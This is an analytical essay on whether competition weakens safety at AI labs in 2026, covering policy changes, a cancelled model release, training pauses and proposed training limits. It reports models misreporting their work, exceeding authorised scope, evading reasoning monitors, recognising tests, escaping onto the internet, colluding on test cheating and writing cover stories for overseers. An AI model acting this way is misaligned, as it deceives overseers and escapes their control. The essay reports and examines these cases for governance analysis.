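Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed that pledge. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. It also told Business Insider, in a statement quoted by Firstpost, that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. This is the clearest on-the-record admission by a frontier lab that competition led it to weaken a written safety commitment.

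Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, argues that if one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while the others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. It therefore gave up the pledge before it had to choose whether to stop while others carried on, and we can't know whether it would have kept its word.

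Anthropic now promises to delay development or release in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. If every competitor with a comparable model can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if doing so would be no more burdensome than it was for the rival, but it won't necessarily delay a launch to do this.

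Both delay promises apply only to what Anthropic calls "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace all of its researchers or that have doubled the pace of AI progress. Even then, neither promise applies if Anthropic is level with two rivals and one of them is careless, because it has no clear lead and not every competitor is safe. Anthropic would feel the most pressure to hurry in this situation. It does say in the policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but that leaves the decision entirely to the company.

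Anthropic also promises less than it recommends. For models that could help a well-funded team develop a new biological weapon, it recommends that developers have security strong enough to stop even well-resourced attackers. In its own plan, the company promises protection at least as strong as it has today, applied to more uses. Some readers will find it frank of the company to admit that it may do less than it thinks the world needs, while others may wonder why they should trust a lab that plans to fall short of its own advice.

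In GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, AI governance researchers describe their initial reaction as "rather negative" but stress that Anthropic did not lower any protection it already had. The February change therefore lowered the standard only for future models.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any lab's safety promises worthless. The damage could spread beyond Anthropic. Other labs will find it harder to justify an expensive promise to their shareholders if the lab best known for caution decided that it couldn't afford one.

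Anthropic's defenders can reply that a promise the company would have broken under pressure was never worth much, and that governments might have relied on it instead of passing laws. The argument that pausing alone would make the world less safe may also be right, but it rests on the belief that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, which is convenient for a company whose revenue depends on being there. Someone with no shares in Anthropic might give that belief less weight.

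Under the new policy, if Anthropic believes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk but wants to proceed partly because rivals are just as dangerous, it must publish a comparison with those rivals and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it.

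### How outsiders grade the labs

In 2024 Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the Washington Post that the public had no real assurance that labs follow their own policies. Anthropic has since promised that about once a year it will commission an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The review won't cover whether the resulting decisions were safe.

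The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades several labs. The institute collects public documents and the labs' answers to a questionnaire, and a panel of outside experts marks each lab on 35 indicators in six areas. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI and would probably welcome low grades, but the panel does the marking.

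SaferAI, a French non-profit, scores how well labs manage risk. In mid-2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Both scoring systems have the same top two labs but differ on whether Google DeepMind ranks above Meta, so a lab's rank depends partly on what the graders choose to count.

These grades came out before Anthropic dropped its pledge and before OpenAI began its expensive monitoring, and either change could alter them. They also don't establish that competition caused the low marks, because a lab with no rivals might manage risk badly too. Graders rely heavily on what labs choose to publish, so a lab could raise its grade by writing a more detailed policy without giving its testers any more time.

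## When have labs held back although it cost them?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and Codex in October. Frontier labs have rarely withheld a model for safety reasons. The timing was awkward because OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it has presented new products, was the next day.

Internal tests found GPT-6.1 Astra more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). The new model sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that it had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI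 Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that The Wall Street Journal didn't name the evaluations.

Jain described a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a task becomes difficult. In a statement in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models but "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope or on how it described its work to users.

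Suppose a company asks an AI agent to move customer records to a new system, but the agent's password doesn't work. A lazy agent gives up, a good one asks for a new password, and an overeager one finds an administrator's password in someone's files and uses it. A customer who looks only at finished work will prefer the overeager agent to the lazy one, at least until they learn how it got access. Training that rewards finished tasks can therefore teach a model to break rules, unless the training also penalises rule-breaking.

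Contrary to what Chen's argument predicts, OpenAI gave up an improvement that customers would have noticed, because of faults that many of them would have missed.

### Other reasons to cancel

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back. An agent that misreports its work is a poor product, because the customer has to check everything it does. Reporters and officials were also looking for the kind of fault Astra had, because models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing had broken into other organisations' systems over the summer. When a fault is that likely to be discovered, even a lab that cares only about profit may do better to wait.

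OpenAI also had other models to sell. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and the company had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before the cancellation. A spokesperson promised more models soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. OpenAI did not abandon the whole 6.1 line, which also included GPT-6.1 Terra, the subject of OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

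OpenAI ended a seven-week gap in the Astra line when it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. OpenAI claimed that the model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

OpenAI hasn't said what the cancellation cost. If a lab takes in $1 billion a week and a better model would have raised sales by 5%, a seven-week delay costs it $350 million. OpenAI was raising money that autumn at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and $350 million is about 0.03% of that. A scandal could easily cost more. On these invented sales figures, the cancellation was a fairly cheap precaution for shareholders, though it was a real sacrifice for the people who had built the model.

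The decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to interpret because its replacement, GPT-6.2, has a fault close to one of the two that Jain gave as reasons for the cancellation. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test for "blocker deception", which means hiding or misdescribing an obstacle that stopped the model from finishing a task. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

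GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI added monitoring and stronger containment for its internal training and testing. Perhaps GPT-6.2 Astra had a milder form of the reporting fault than the cancelled model, or the extra safeguards made up for it. OpenAI may also have become less willing to wait after seven weeks. Outsiders would need both models' scores on the same tests to tell these explanations apart.

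Even those scores would need careful interpretation. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, describes a study of models that often reason about the test they are taking. The models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. But models that scored better in the tests also tended to behave better in use, so a drop from one version to the next, like the one Jain reported, is still a reason for concern.

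### The pauses in training

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had withdrawn a model because of a problem the public didn't know about. The model, which staff were using internally, had ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private. It hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI took the model down until researchers could control it better, then returned it to internal use with improved safeguards, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. No law required the withdrawal. An employee who posts as Roon wrote that it came "at expense to internal acceleration", meaning that it slowed OpenAI's own research.

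This decision is good evidence that a lab will sometimes accept a delay for safety's sake when no customer is watching. Public embarrassment can't explain it, although managers may have worried about a leak. Yet OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose the incident, and in the meantime it celebrated the same model's mathematical ability without mentioning the misbehaviour.

The later pauses followed incidents that had become public. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks in August on models it intended to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In late September it halted training of its top models on tasks that used external tools. It had resumed this training by 17 November, with the models cut off from the internet.

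Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. It later said it had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. In mid-September Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He said this while suggesting that the industry didn't need to slow down, so he had a reason to present Meta as already careful enough.

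A security failure explains most of the OpenAI and Anthropic pauses quite well. A company whose software is breaking into other people's computers has to fix the problem or face lawsuits, whatever it believes about the future of AI. Both labs lost time, but each lost less ground to the other because both stopped some work in the same summer. A lab pausing for months while everyone else carried on would be much stronger evidence of restraint, but none did so in 2026.

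A lab that keeps a finished model to itself gives up less than it seems to. Anthropic, for instance, has an unreleased "research" version of Claude, which one of its mathematicians used to produce a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The company can't sell access to this model, but its researchers can use it to build the next one, and its rivals can't study it. Anthropic may even gain an advantage over rivals that release everything.

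But a model kept inside a lab can still harm people outside it, as the Hugging Face breach showed. Models also write much of the code that labs use to develop and monitor later models, as Transformer points out, so a flaw in one model could spread to later ones without any release.

### What employees say about their bosses

The Wall Street Journal described OpenAI's researchers in September 2026 as euphoric because an internal model had, the company claimed, solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The article, which also ran in the Hindustan Times as *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, said they had made the attempt after seeing rumours that Anthropic had already succeeded, and that people at OpenAI saw the result as a victory in a commercial race.

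Few customers need a proof of a famous theorem, so the episode suggests that rivalry between labs can drive work that no buyer has asked for, much as structural biologists race to publish first. It offers little evidence on whether OpenAI neglected safety to get the proof.

On the same day, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic because he feared the labs were building self-improving systems that could destroy humanity. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. Some staff, like Thomas, care more about safety than about the value of their shares. They can slow a lab down by objecting from inside, or by leaving and telling the public why.

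In late November, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at OpenAI and Anthropic spoke to Axios. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought the control problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. The sources said that some models hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them.

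Researchers and employees with direct knowledge of the models told Axios they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Several thought executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us", giving the delayed training as an example.

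IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* notes that neither company directly answered the charge about profit. But the charge is a prediction, and the models that worried these employees were still unreleased when they spoke. Axios's two dozen sources knew about the debates, but not all of them necessarily distrusted their bosses. Worried employees are also probably more willing to talk to a reporter than contented ones. Still, accounts from this many people at two rival companies are harder to dismiss than one supplier's story about unnamed researchers, and these people have seen models that nobody outside can test.

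On the day Axios published its report, Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time, in early trading. There is no evidence that the report caused the fall. But a share price below the offer price makes the next expensive delay harder to explain to investors, even though Anthropic's shareholders can't easily overrule its founders.

### Why labs say they can't slow down alone

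Labs argue that if one of them slowed down alone, it would only hand the lead to less careful rivals. Anthropic has used this argument to defend dropping its pledge to pause. The campaigner Max Tegmark compared lab executives to figures in a Greek tragedy, well-meaning people "trapped in this race to the bottom".

Whether an agreement could free them depends on what each lab would do if its rival really did slow down. Suppose there are two labs, and the numbers show how good each outcome is for the first one:

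| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab slows down** | 3 | 0 |
| **Lab races** | 4 | 2 |

Both labs would be better off slowing down together, which gives them 3 each, than racing, which gives them 2 each. But whatever one lab does, the other does better by racing. Even a lab that was certain its rival would slow down would still race, so trust won't solve this problem. That lab would slow down too only if racing carried a penalty of more than 1, such as a fine or the loss of a large customer.

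Now suppose the lab is so worried about causing a disaster that racing alone is worth only 2.5 to it. It would then rather slow down if its rival did. But because slowing down alone is worth nothing, it will do so only if it is more than 80% sure that the rival will too. Outside evaluators who could confirm that the rival had slowed down might therefore be enough to change the lab's decision, without any fine.

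Executives' public calls for a joint slowdown can't show which kind of agreement would work. These executives talk as if they were in the second situation, but an executive in the first would say the same thing, because a lab that intends to race gains most when its rival slows down.

### What the labs and governments have tried

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) called for outside evaluators working inside the labs, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. He also said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous*, 2026). Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed that development needed to slow.

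A lab would lose less by taking longer over its tests if its rivals slowed down too. By December the four men had endorsed a shared slowdown, but they had not announced a common speed or a penalty for exceeding it. OpenAI and Anthropic were still releasing models and competing for the same business customers.

Amodei and Altman promised to give outside evaluators early access to their systems. Evaluators inside a lab would make it harder to hide a rushed test or a bad result, and they could reassure rivals that the lab was keeping its word. Such access proved useful after the Hugging Face breach, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the agents' records and described how the agents had used a hidden message board to share ways of cheating on tests. But METR needed OpenAI's permission to read the records, and it did so only after the damage was done. An evaluator can do more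 before a launch, especially if it can publish without asking the lab.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord, promising internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. If an auditor reports problems to the board, directors can't easily claim later that they didn't know. But the accord has no legal force, and Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* describes it as a promise to "self-police". A company that skipped an audit because it seemed too slow or too revealing would not be fined, though it would face some bad publicity and perhaps the president's anger.

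State laws go slightly further. California already requires the largest developers to report on the risks of their internal models, normally every three months. One scientific adviser in a state office reviews the reports. An earlier version of the bill would have made the reports public, but lawmakers dropped that requirement after fierce opposition from companies. New York's RAISE Act, which has nearly identical wording on internal use, takes effect in 2027. Illinois will require outside audits from January 2028.

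The Illinois auditors will check whether a lab followed its own safety plan, but not whether the plan was any good. A lab that promises eight weeks of testing and does six would fail, while one that promises two weeks and does two would pass. The audits discourage labs from breaking promises, but also give them a reason to promise less. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which works on AI legislation, told Transformer that the state laws require labs to publish more but don't require their safety practices to meet "any minimum bar for quality".

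### A speed limit for training

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, offered the most specific proposal on 22 November. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggested that labs agree not to train models beyond a certain level until they have better ways to understand and monitor them. He wants to base the limit partly on log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

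log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(next token),

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens. A lower score means better predictions. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on the company's internal code, and the model that began producing major mathematical results scored about 0.76. With natural logarithms, the first is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the second between 2.1. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

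A common limit would directly change the incentive to race, since no lab could gain by going past it first. But it is difficult to measure every lab in the same way. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. A model that divides the passage into 1,500 tokens has a loss of 0.80 per token, while one that divides it into 2,000 has a loss of 0.60 and appears to have broken a limit of 0.70. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, though labs would still need to agree on the test text.

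Pachocki acknowledged that the measure misses improvements made after the first stage of training. A lab at the limit could keep making its model more capable through reinforcement learning. Labs under a cap would also benefit from a measure that underrates their models, the reverse of their incentive on a leaderboard.

Publishing the scores put OpenAI at a disadvantage by showing competitors where it stands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for accepting that disadvantage. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, though, telling every team how close its rivals are can make a race more dangerous, so publishing scores without an agreed limit could increase the danger. When OpenAI published its scores, no comparable ones were available from other labs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics,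 wants an AI speed limit*, and it was unclear whether rivals would accept a shared limit.

### Does talk of danger help the labs?

Some critics think the labs are calling for limits because limits would be good for business. Cheaper open-weight Chinese models are catching up. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September 2026 Mozilla estimate that open models, including the Chinese ones, were about four months behind the leading closed American models. Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, called the timing of the labs' requests for pacing "very suspicious". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warned against letting the companies form "a safety cartel".

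Both think the labs' concern is partly genuine. They argue that a rule can both reduce danger and protect large companies. For example, a costly licence for every advanced model would be a small expense for OpenAI but might put a start-up out of business. An agreement to slow down could also let the leading labs spend less on computing and keep their customers, if cheaper rivals could not enter the market.

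The timing of the share sales has also raised suspicion. In June, three days after filing confidential papers for its share sale, Anthropic announced that it was on a path towards AI that improves itself and said the world needed a way to slow or pause development. Within a week, OpenAI announced similar plans and gave a similar warning on the same day that it disclosed its own filing. A warning that a product may soon change the world also gives investors reason to think it could be extremely valuable. Sceptics quoted by the Journal suggested that both labs had financial reasons to delay going public and were presenting them as concern for safety.

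The people who dismiss the warnings have interests of their own. Jensen Huang, who called them "doomsday narratives", runs Nvidia, which would sell the labs fewer chips if they trained less. President Trump, who has called the danger a "hoax", wants credit for the AI boom.

Commercial advantage explains the labs' support for limits that would also bind their rivals much better than it explains the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. By cancelling, OpenAI gave competitors an opportunity, and it told customers that its newest model misreported its own work. A lab trying to advertise a model's power would be unlikely to choose that fault. The critics have stronger evidence in the companies' fight to keep California's risk reports private, since publication would have done them little harm unless the reports contained something they didn't want people to read.
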